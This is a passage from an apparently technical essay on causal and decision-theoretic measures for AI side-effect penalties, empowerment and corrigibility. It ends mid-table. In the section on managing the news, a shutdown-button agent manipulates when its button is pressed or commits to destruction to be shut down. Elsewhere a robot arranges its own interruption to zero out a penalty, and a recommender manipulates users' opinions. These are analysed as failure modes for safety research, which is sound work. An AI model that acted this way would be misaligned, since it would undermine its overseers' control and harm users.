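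Directed information removes the effect of recorded readings but not of hidden causes. With one button press and one lamp reading, it equals the ordinary mutual information, 1 bit, even though the button has no effect on the lamp.

### Measuring the gap with the do-operator

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, connects these ideas to Pearl's interventions. The connection starts from a sequence of events with no hidden common causes. For two steps,

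P(s₁, s₂ | do(a₁, a₂)) = P(s₁ | a₁) P(s₂ | a₁, s₁, a₂)

The result is the product of the readings' probabilities, each given everything before it, without the factors for how the agent chose its actions. Information theorists had independently arrived at the same product while studying channels with feedback.

Raginsky then measures how far conditioning is from intervening:

gap = Σₐ P(a) Σᵧ P(y|a) log₂ [P(y|a) / P(y|do(a))]

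and shows that this is a directed information from the outcome to the action, the reverse of the direction in which influence runs. If it is zero, observation gives the causal effect and no experiment is necessary. The back-door condition has a version in the same terms. Adjusting for variables that the action doesn't affect gives the right answer if and only if the gap, computed with those variables known, is zero. At the harmless dam gate the gap is about 0.15 bits, which is all the mutual information between gate and damage. It disappears once the log includes the weather.

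For the heating, the gap is 1 bit, even though heating and comfort have no mutual information. Raginsky also suggests that an action has no causal effect if the gap equals its mutual information with all the other variables. The heating is a counterexample. Both quantities are 1 bit because they depend only on logged days, and the heating suits the weather on all of those days.

### Can one measure causal flow without intervening?

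Interventions are often impractical, and Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, looks for a way to do without them. In Ay's main example, an output Z copies one input, Y, and ignores another, X. If X and Y always agree, the usual formulas can attribute all the information in Z to X. Ay traces this error to a "ghost channel", the conditional probability P(z|x), which is defined mathematically but corresponds to no mechanism.

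The remedy is to condition only on what the mechanism uses. The method takes P(z|x,y), groups values of X that give the same distribution over Z for every value of Y, and conditions on the group instead of the value. Since X has no effect on Z here, all its values fall into one group, so the causal flow from X is zero and the causal flow from Y is the whole bit. The method also gives the right answer for the lamp, where the button's flow is zero because the button makes no difference once the wish is fixed.

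Calculating the effect of setting the button doesn't require anyone to touch it, but it does require knowing how the lamp would behave if the button and the wish disagreed. If they always agree in the log, that knowledge has to come from another source, such as a wiring diagram or an earlier experiment.

Ay's method doesn't help in the heating example. The causal flows from the two inputs always add up to the total mutual information between the inputs and the output. Because the flat is always comfortable, that total is zero, and so is each flow. Ay's measure describes the information that flows while the system runs as usual, whereas empowerment depends on what the woman could do, so calculating it requires the outcome probabilities for actions she doesn't take.

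### Setting or predicting people's actions

Several researchers have proposed that an AI should keep human empowerment high. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with two other measures of a person's power. In its model, a human and a robot both see the full state of the world and act at the same time. The human has one goal from a list, and the robot doesn't know which.

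To calculate the human's empowerment, they set the human's actions and predict the robot's. With h for the human's action, r for the robot's and π for the robot's policy, the channel is

P(s′ | s, h) = Σᵣ π(r | s) P(s′ | s, h, r)

The maximum is over every policy the human could follow, including policies that respond to what has happened so far, so this is closed-loop empowerment. The robot's choice depends only on the visible state, so logged data would give the same channel as an experiment, provided the human had tried every action in every state.

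The second measure comes from a proposal that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in August 2026. For each goal g on the list, it takes the probability C(g) that the human would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines these:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has 0 bits. The robot sets the human's goal hypothetically, one goal at a time, and predicts the human's actions from a model of how people behave. They suggest that the robot should aim to increase a long-term total of this power, which it can do without knowing what anyone wants.

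Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a third measure, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the human's goal and the course of events. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

| Measure | Human's goal | Human's actions | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | not used | set | predicted from its policy |
| Individual power | set, one at a time | predicted from a model | predicted from its policy |
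| Goal revelation | drawn at random | follow from the goal | follow from its policy |

They prove that goal revelation is never greater than the directed information from the human's actions to events, which is never greater than empowerment. If no course of events satisfies two goals at once, high individual power also guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation.

The first of these results depends on the robot not knowing the goal. In the lamp example, the assistant does know it. If we set the man's wish, the lamp changes to match, so individual power and goal revelation are both at their maximum of 1 bit. If we set his button press, it has no effect, so his empowerment is zero. The man can't overrule the assistant if it misreads him, and only the measure that sets his actions detects this. Someone who cares only whether people get what they want might still accept this arrangement.

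Even when actions are set, empowerment can favour useless control over useful control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can either help a person with four possible goals or block all four and offer a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. Over three steps, the person can flip one switch or none each time, which gives 8³ possible sequences of events and 9 bits of empowerment. With the robot's help, the person can reach any of the goals but has only 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises human empowerment would therefore choose the board. Every probability in this calculation is interventional and correct, but the measure gives flipping useless switches as much weight as reaching goals.

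Csaky describes a similar failure in agents that maximise their own empowerment, such as a robot that controls a light switch and ignores the latch it was supposed to examine. The proposed test uses intervention, so a variable counts as relevant only if setting it would improve the agent's later evidence about its target or change how well it does the task. The value the agent has chosen for the variable doesn't count as evidence.

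A different weakness of goal revelation is that it doesn't measure whether people get the goals they choose. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and an interface delivers the one a person chooses 90% of the time and otherwise delivers neither. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each choice leads to the other goal, revelation is still 0.9 bits, though the person never gets what they want. Individual power does change with the swap, because it depends on whether the person reached the goal they were pursuing.

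The measures often give different results even without such traps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The same state was best by both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of them, and by both goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by individual power in only 41.8%.

For systems already in use, one can calculate a lower bound on goal revelation from logs. The bound compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random. If people with four equally likely goals succeed 90% of the time, and a typical interaction satisfies one goal, the lower bound is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

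This calculation assumes that the system has no influence on which goals people bring to it. But people who find that an assistant can't do something will probably stop asking for it. Their success rate will then go up as their options shrink, and the log will contain only the requests they still make. Someone would have to try the other requests to find out what people could do with them.

Who counts as a person in the calculation also matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one human's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the environments tested. Nothing in the assistant's objective discouraged this, because the bystander's actions appeared there only as part of the surroundings.

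## Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence about its impact?

An agent that plans with an impact penalty has to predict what would happen if it did nothing. It can treat its own inaction as evidence about the world, as it would treat another machine's inaction, or only as an act with consequences. Philosophers call these approaches evidential and causal decision theory. The causal approach is safer for most side-effect measures, but it can miss a loss that many identical agents cause together.

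### Two ways to evaluate one's own act

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case on which the theories disagree. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes you believe that the million is there with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. An evidential agent uses these conditional probabilities to value the opaque box alone at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent takes both, because the million is already either there or not, and taking both brings $1,000 more in either case.

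Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two calculations side by side. With s for the hidden state of the world, a for the action and u(e) for the utility of an outcome e, they are

evidential value = Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

causal value = Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

These are the conditional and adjusted sums from the dam example, except that the probabilities are now the agent's own beliefs. The theories can disagree whenever the action is evidence about something it doesn't affect. Everitt and colleagues think such situations are fairly common, because employers, spouses and parents all predict other people's choices, and a predictor of an AI may be able to read its source code. The predictions don't have to be good either, since with the prizes above, an evidential agent would take one box if the predictor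 were right just 50.1% of the time.

Their other example is closer to the problem of side effects. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and makes them ill. An agent that enjoys petting kittens is offered one. An evidential agent refuses because petting the kitten would be a sign of infection, while a causal agent pets it because petting doesn't cause the infection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent should choose the effective act over the one that is merely a good sign.

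### When doing nothing is a sign of a fault

Suppose an AI agent manages a refrigerated vaccine storeroom, and one power supply feeds both the agent's computer and the cooling. The supply is faulty on 1% of days, and the agent can't observe the fault. On those days, the fault usually freezes the agent's output, so the agent does nothing with probability 0.9, and the day's batch spoils with probability 0.8. When the supply is sound, the agent does nothing with probability 0.01, and if it does nothing, the batch spoils with probability 0.02.

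In 10,000 days there are 100 with a fault, and the agent does nothing on 90 of them. It also does nothing on 99 of the 9,900 sound days. A fault therefore has probability 90/189 ≈ 0.48 given a no-op, and the expected damage is

E[Y | A=no-op] = 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.02 ≈ 0.39

If an engineer makes the agent do nothing, its inaction is no longer a sign of anything, and the expected damage is

E[Y | do(A=no-op)] = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028

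Suppose the agent considers a plan to stack deliveries against the cooling vents, which would spoil the batch with probability 0.39. The agent's penalty is the absolute difference in expected damage between the plan and the no-op.

| Plan | Penalty by conditioning | Penalty by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Stack deliveries against the vents | 0 | 0.36 |
| Stack them elsewhere, with no effect on the cooling | 0.37 | 0 |

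The conditional penalty is zero if the agent blocks the vents and large if it leaves them clear. If the penalty counted only increases in damage, it would be zero for both plans.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar mistake. An agent is confident that it will take the left-hand path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do other harmful things, so going right looks terrible to the agent even if the path itself is harmless. Here the mistake deters the agent from a harmless action, but in an impact measure, the same mistake about the no-op makes harmful actions look acceptable by comparison.

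Baselines often involve a long run of inaction, so it matters how an agent reasons about a series of its own actions. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that condition on each action as they come to it, agents that condition on their whole plan from the start, and agents that intervene on each action. In their version of the parasite example, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole plan knows that it would refuse a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't go to the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor, because it has not yet refused a kitten.

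In the storeroom, suppose that a fault lasts for two days, that it makes each day's no-op likely in the same way, and that the agent learns nothing between the days. These are its predictions for two days of inaction:

| Method | Expected damage, day 1 | Expected damage, day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on each no-op in turn | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Condition on both from the start | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intervene on today's no-op, treat yesterday's as evidence | 0.03 | 0.39 |
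| Intervene on both | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The third row uses the causal formula of Everitt and colleagues, which treats past actions as evidence about the hidden state. This makes sense for a no-op the agent actually chose. But in a baseline calculation the earlier no-ops are hypothetical too, so by the second day the formula repeats the original error. Sequence models that learn from their own outputs can make the same mistake. To avoid it, the agent has to keep the probability of a fault at 0.01 throughout the imagined period of inaction.

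### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis objected that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues found that an agent can manage the news even if it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, because its objective may contain a conditional expectation.

They study an agent with a shutdown button. The designers want it to shut down when somebody presses the button, but not to care whether anybody does. They give it an ordinary utility U_N if the button stays unpressed. If somebody presses it, the agent gets a utility U_S that rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

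f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here "; a" means that the probabilities are those that result from taking action a. The correction replaces the utility the agent expects from shutting down with the utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed; a] whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

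But the agent can still gain by choosing when the button gets pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility conditional on no press is 10. The agent would give up almost 5 units of utility to build this arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

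Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Intervening does fix the coin example. If we set the button to "not pressed" from outside, the coin lands heads half the time with or without the arm, and both options are worth 5. But the agent still wouldn't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that machines it builds also obey the button, because the correction makes up for anything it loses under U_S, even if both expectations are interventional.

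A side-effect penalty can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot scratches the floor on 10% of its runs, and its designers calculate the penalty only from runs that nobody interrupts. The robot can reduce its penalty to zero by getting somebody to stop it each time it scratches the floor. Armstrong and Levinstein's switch-on baseline is safer in this respect, because the AI can't influence whether the gas blocked the signal.

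Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Newcomb's problem illustrates Lewis's charge poorly, because some theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to good news. They instead imagine kidnappers who toss a coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. After a red light, the prisoner can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

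If he doesn't pay, a red light means he faces torture with probability 0.9. If he pays, the red light may be a second-round light that followed a green one, in which case the two lights cancel out and the probability is 0.5. His overall estimate therefore falls between 0.5 and 0.9. An evidential agent who dreads torture enough will pay, even though the coin has already landed. The calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason when you don't know which round you are in, and Isaacs and Levinstein show that a rival view blocks it. If the disputed view is right, an evidential agent with a penalty on expected damage might pay to make its own damage alarm less informative.

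### Actions the agent is certain not to take

Conditioning on inaction also fails when an agent is certain it will act because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, the conditional probability is then 0/0. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, and *mixed strategy ratifiability implies cdt edt* sets a minimum probability for each action.

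A small probability makes the calculation possible, but the result may be absurd, as with the gas that rarely blocked the signal. In the storeroom, suppose the agent becomes more reliable and does nothing on only 0.1% of sound days instead of 1%. A no-op then means a fault with probability 0.90, and the expected damage given a no-op rises from 0.39 to 0.72. If the agent always acts on sound days, the expected damage given a no-op is 0.80. A conditional penalty therefore excuses more damage when the agent acts more reliably on sound days.

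Huttegger handles zero-probability acts in Newcomb's problem by taking the limit as their probability approaches zero. In the storeroom, this method gives no single answer, because the limit depends on how the probabilities shrink. If the no-op always remains 90 times as likely with a fault as without one, the probability of a fault given a no-op stays at 0.48. If the no-op becomes equally likely in both cases, that probability is 0.01, the same as under intervention.

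Demski and Garrabrant consider occasionally forcing the agent to take each action at random. If the fault can't affect the random draw, the agent can get the correct figure of 0.028 by conditioning on the draw having selected the no-op. The agent must not be able to predict when its action will be random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones.

Even then, an action taken once at random may have different consequences from the same action taken regularly. They imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a single random theft, but would never hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy. Similarly, if the storeroom agent takes one random day off, nobody will find out how the staff would cope if it were always off.

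An agent that reasons by logical proof can choose a worse option because it has proved that the better one would bring it less. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that knows its own program can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so would bring it more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So one can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that any statement for which one can prove this does have a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

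An impact measure that relied on such statements could accept "If I did nothing, the storeroom would burn down" from any agent that always does something. Intervening avoids both this problem and the division by zero, because it replaces the rule that produces the action and doesn't require the action's probability. The agent still needs a model of the effects of an act it never performs, and it can't learn those effects from its own log.

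### When the choice carries no further news

Some evidential theorists argue that a well-informed agent would not make these mistakes. Suppose you feel a tickle in your finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something like a tickle, because anything that influences its choice must act through its beliefs and desires, which it can know. If T is this self-knowledge, his claim is that P(s | a, T) = P(s | T), which makes the evidential and causal values equal.

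The argument holds in a modified version of the storeroom example. Suppose the agent can see a voltmeter that reads low on 90% of days with a fault and 1% of days without one, and the agent does nothing exactly when the reading is low. The fault now influences the agent only through a reading it can see. When the reading is normal, the probability of a fault is 0.001, and the expected damage from doing nothing is 0.021 whether the agent conditions or intervenes. The agent would receive a penalty of about 0.37 for blocking the vents on such a day under either method.

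However, this agent always acts on days with a normal reading, so the expectation conditional on its doing nothing is again undefined (0/0). The more completely an agent knows what determines its choice, the less probability it can assign to any other choice. The tickle defence therefore works only if some randomness unrelated to the fault remains in the agent's behaviour.

Philosophers also disagree about whether deliberation produces this self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent that leans towards whichever act currently looks better, and whose choice provides less new evidence as the agent becomes more certain what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can fail to settle on either act. When it is nearly sure it will take one box, its choice provides so little new evidence that taking both starts to look better. As it moves back towards indecision, taking one box looks better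 again. Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because it can still learn more about its inclinations. In Huttegger's model, the correlation between the choice and the money keeps weakening, and the agent ends up taking both boxes from almost any starting point.

Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents but thought decision theory should also cover partly rational ones, whose choices may be influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires. The original storeroom agent is in this position, because the fault freezes its output without changing anything it can observe. Huttegger agrees that the two theories can disagree in such cases, which he describes as ones where the agent doesn't expect to be fully effective. This exception is serious for a side-effect measure, because designers want the measure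 to work when the agent is malfunctioning.

### A hundred agents at one well

Suppose 100 agents each manage irrigation for one farm, and the farms share a well that fails if 50 or more agents draw from it. The agents run the same program on the same data, so they all draw, and the well fails.

If we intervene on one agent and make it stop, the other 99 still draw and the well still fails, so each agent's measured impact is zero, as with the two AIs that back each other up. If an agent conditions on not drawing, it learns that the other 99 don't draw either, since they all make the same choice. The well then survives, so the agent's penalty for drawing reflects the whole loss.

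*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a more general argument for taking account of what a choice reveals. An agent must choose between two bets on the same proposition. The first wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 or loses $10 under the same conditions. The first bet is better by $9 either way, so a causal agent takes it. But the proposition is true if and only if the agent takes the second bet, so a causal agent is certain to lose $1 and an evidential agent is certain to win $1. Evidential agents also usually do better in Newcomb's problem, leaving with $1 million while causal agents usually leave with $1,000.

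I find the well a convincing case against intervening on one agent at a time, but conditioning also has problems there, because it penalizes each of the 100 agents for the whole well. Suppose the water each farm gains is worth 2% of the well. Together the farms would gain twice what the well is worth, but each agent compares its own 2% with a penalty of 100% and leaves the water alone. To correct this, designers would have to divide the penalty among the agents or credit each agent with all the farms' gains.

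Conditioning also reveals the loss only because the agents' choices are correlated. If 100 different companies had built the agents and each drew water for unrelated reasons, learning that one had stopped would be no evidence about whether the others had. Each agent's conditional impact would be zero, even though the well would still fail.

### Intervening on the shared policy

A causal theorist can reply that we intervened on the wrong thing. The 100 agents run one program, so we should change the program. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this possible by adding a variable to the causal graph for the rule that an agent follows. With D for the decision and D̃ for the rule behind it, an agent can calculate any of

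E[U | D=d]

E[U | do(D=d)]

E[U | do(D̃=d̃)]

If the developer of the irrigation agents sends out an update instructing them not to draw, all 100 stop and the well survives. The update is an ordinary physical intervention. The same kind of intervention also gives the right answer in the storeroom example, because installing a rule of permanent inaction there provides no evidence about the power supply.

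| Method | Storeroom: expected damage from doing nothing | Well: loss attributed to drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one agent's act | 0.39 | the whole well |
| Intervene on one agent's act | 0.028 | none |
| Intervene on the shared rule | 0.028 | the whole well |

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on a policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action. This doesn't contradict the table, because they use "policy" to mean one agent's plan for its own future actions, and setting that plan affects no other agent. They acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between copies of the same program.

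MacDermott and colleagues note that an experimenter can measure the effect of a rule by randomly assigning rules, rather than actions, to similar agents. The measured effect would include people's reactions to the rule. If the storeroom's owners learned that their agent would never act again, they would probably buy another one, so the baseline would be a storeroom with a replacement agent. Someone who wants to know what the agent adds to an otherwise unmanaged storeroom would have to rule out a replacement.

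The reply is weaker when the agents don't share a program that somebody can edit. Two developers might train separate agents that behave alike because they learned from similar data, but changing one agent's program has no physical effect on the other's. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent that intervenes on its own rule in the ordinary physical sense will still betray an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

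*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent should intervene on the output of its decision function, which it treats as a logical fact that holds wherever that function runs. Such an agent cooperates with its twin. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to determine empirically what would follow from changing a logical fact. The problem is harder still when agents are only similar. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over a near-copy should fall off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how this would work.

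MacDermott and colleagues think conditioning on the rule, instead of on the act, is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only observations, and in the storeroom example it gives 0.028, because the fault freezes the agent's output without changing its rule. It would give a misleading result if owners tended to install inactive agents in storerooms with bad wiring, since the rule would then be evidence of a fault.

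Intervening on a shared program can also miss the loss when the loss is a dormant effect, like that of the disconnected backup pump. Suppose two developers each supply 50 of the irrigation agents, and their designs have nothing in common. If either developer stops its agents, the other 50 still draw water and the well fails. Conditioning on one developer's program doesn't help, because it gives no information about what the other's agents will do. Only stopping both programs at once would reveal the loss, and neither developer can do that alone.

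## What do causal influence diagrams show about side-effect penalties?

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decision and its goal. Before training an agent, designers can use the diagram to work out which parts of the world the agent would have a reason to change and which it would change only by accident. The diagrams also show that a side-effect penalty gives the agent a reason to control the thing the penalty protects.

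Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to get them by manipulating people with polarising posts. In the diagram, a rectangle stands for the decision D (which posts to show), a diamond for the utility U (the number of clicks), and an ordinary node O for the user's opinions after seeing the posts. Arrows run from the posts to the opinions and the clicks, and from the opinions to the clicks. An arrow into the decision would mean that the agent observes something before it chooses.

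Calculations require a structural causal influence model. Like the model of the office, it has a function and a chance factor for every variable, except that the decision has no function until a policy supplies one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the system can show political or apolitical posts. Political posts outrage half of all users, and apolitical posts outrage nobody. A user clicks 5 times a day if shown political posts or 4 times if shown apolitical ones, and an outraged user clicks 4 more times. Political posts get 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 clicks on average and apolitical posts get 4, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

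### Influence that helps the agent reach its goal

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its influence on that variable changes its utility. For the opinions O, the condition is

E[U with O = O_d | x] ≠ E[U | x]

Here x is what the agent observes, and O_d is the value the opinions would have taken if the agent had chosen d. On the left, the opinions take that value, but the agent still shows the posts its optimal policy selects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative d and some observations that can occur.

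In the example, the system still shows political posts, but we give each user the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical posts. The system then gets 5 clicks instead of 7, so it has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

The graphical test checks for a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, as in posts → opinions → clicks. No choice of functions can produce the incentive without such a path, and at least some choice does when the path exists. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one exists or show how strong it is.

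An earlier version, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), explains why the path has to start at the decision. Previous work asked whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable at will. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

An agent can have this incentive without choosing its policy for the sake of the influence. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) discusses two tests of intent. The first is whether the best policy would lose its advantage without the influence. Here it would not, because political posts would still earn 5 clicks and apolitical posts 4. The second is whether the inferior policy would catch up if it had the same influence. It would not, because apolitical posts would earn 6 clicks and political posts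 7. If political posts attracted only 3 clicks from calm users, they would still win 5 clicks to 4, but only because of the outrage, and both tests would then detect intent.

### Influence that comes with the task

Now suppose that outraged users click no more than calm ones. Political posts still get more clicks, 5 to 4, and still outrage half the users. But the system no longer has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because its clicks don't depend on them. The outrage is purely a side effect, like a vase that a robot breaks while taking the shortest route across a room.

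To cover such cases, Carey defines an impact incentive. An agent has one if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(O^π, O^π′)] > c

where π′ is a baseline policy, δ is a measure of distance and c is a threshold. O^π and O^π′ are the opinions of the same user, with the same chance factors, under the two policies. Let δ be 1 if the user is outraged under one policy but not the other, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is to show apolitical posts, the average distance is 0.5, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that.

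A diagram allows an impact incentive on a variable if the variable and some utility node both descend from the decision, even on separate branches. Both conditions are needed because no policy can change a variable that doesn't descend from the decision, and if no utility node descends from the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has zero distance from itself. An agent's decisions nearly always affect its utility, so in practice the test picks out everything the agent can affect. It is therefore useful for listing possible side effects but much less useful for deciding which ones to worry about.

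Requiring every optimal policy to have the effect can also miss side effects. If the robot has two equally fast routes and only one goes through the vase, some optimal policy leaves the vase whole, so there is no impact incentive. A trained robot might still take the route through the vase.

The impact incentive also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is an existing feed that already shows political posts, the optimal policy changes nothing, so there is no impact incentive. The instrumental control incentive still remains when outrage brings clicks, because it doesn't depend on a baseline policy.

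### Correlation without influence

Both concepts depend on what would happen under a different decision or policy, so neither applies merely because the decision and the outcome are correlated. Suppose posts have no effect on opinions, but the system detects which users are already outraged and shows them political posts. Political posts and outrage are then correlated in the log. In the diagram, the arrow runs from opinions to posts, so each user's opinions are the same under every policy. Likewise, an agent operating the harmless dam gate would have neither incentive on flood damage, although conditioning gave the gate an apparent impact of 0.33.

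| Case | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts cause outrage, which brings clicks | yes | yes |
| The same, but the baseline feed is also political | yes | no |
| Political posts cause outrage, which brings no clicks | no | yes |
| One of two equally fast routes goes through a vase | no | no |
| The system shows political posts to people already outraged | no | no |

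These answers depend on the diagram being correct, and experiments on the agent's policy may not be enough to establish that. Carey describes a model in which a variable W copies the decision, so W = D, and the utility is U = W + D. In a rival model, W = D again but U = 2D, with no arrow from W to U. The two models give identical results under every policy, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. Telling them apart requires changing W without changing the decision. For the recommender, that means changing people's opinions by some other means while showing them the same posts.

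### Adding the penalty to the diagram

A penalty for changing opinions needs a comparison with the opinions the user would otherwise have had. Carey draws this as a twin graph, which contains an actual and a hypothetical version of events. In the actual version, the recommended posts lead to influenced opinions and clicks. In the hypothetical version, inert posts lead to counterfactual opinions. A single node for the user's original opinions has arrows into both versions, so they describe the same person. The influenced and counterfactual opinions each have an arrow into a new utility node, the impact measure. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the agent now maximises the expected value of

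U − λ · δ(O^π, O^π′)

A policy that does this has the smallest average impact of any policy with the same expected number of clicks.

The new node also creates a path from posts through influenced opinions to utility, which is the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. If outrage brings no clicks and λ is 4, political posts now earn 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 and apolitical posts earn 4, so the system shows apolitical posts and outrages nobody. But if it showed apolitical posts and users had the opinions that political posts would have given them, its utility would fall to 4 − 2 = 2. The penalty therefore gives the system an incentive to control users' opinions, to which it was previously indifferent.

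The penalty can't work without this incentive, but the penalty doesn't limit the agent to harmless ways of keeping opinions at the baseline. If the system could hide comments, it might show an interesting post and then hide the comments that would have changed people's minds. A robot that locks out a visitor who might drop a vase has the same kind of incentive.

Carey thinks active control is sometimes desirable, for instance when a recommender could suppress posts by political content creators who are drawing users into extremism. The twin graph supports this, because the users in the hypothetical version see only inert posts. But if a television programme changes people's minds, it does so in both versions, and the system would incur a penalty for changing them back. Designers who only want to stop the system from exploiting people's opinions could use a path-specific objective, which ignores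 clicks gained that way.

### The same people or the same proportions?

Nobody can observe one user under two policies. Carey therefore suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under each policy, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P^π(O) ‖ P^π′(O))

Both distributions are interventional, so designers can estimate them by randomly assigning users to the two policies. But the distributions contain no information about who is affected.

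Suppose an app has 1,000 users, half of whom work at night. The baseline policy sends notifications at noon and wakes the 500 night workers. The agent sends them at midnight and wakes the 500 day workers. Half the users lose sleep under either policy, so the divergence is zero. But the agent has changed the outcome for every user, so the average case-by-case distance is 1, the maximum.

If the designers record who works at night, they can compare the policies within each group and see the reversal. As with Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the divergence would be infinite, so the designers would need a bounded measure of distance. Recording more about each user brings the two kinds of measure closer together, but the designers would still miss a reversal along a trait they hadn't recorded.

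An experiment can at least put bounds on the share of users whose outcome differs between the agent's policy and the baseline. If a share p of users lose sleep under the agent's policy and a share q under the baseline, the share whose outcome differs is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If p and q are both 50%, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, but if both are 1%, it is at most 2%. So comparing distributions can miss a large reversal only if the outcome is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

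If all that matters is how many people sleep badly, the distribution is enough. But the day workers might reasonably object that the agent woke them up, even though as many other people slept better. Medical statisticians disagree about whether decisions should consider this kind of complaint.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it.

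For an action a and a default action ā, they define

expected harm = E[max(0, U_ā − U_a)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U_a − U_ā)]

where U_a and U_ā are the same person's utility under each action. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the treatments compare as follows:

| | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
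|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
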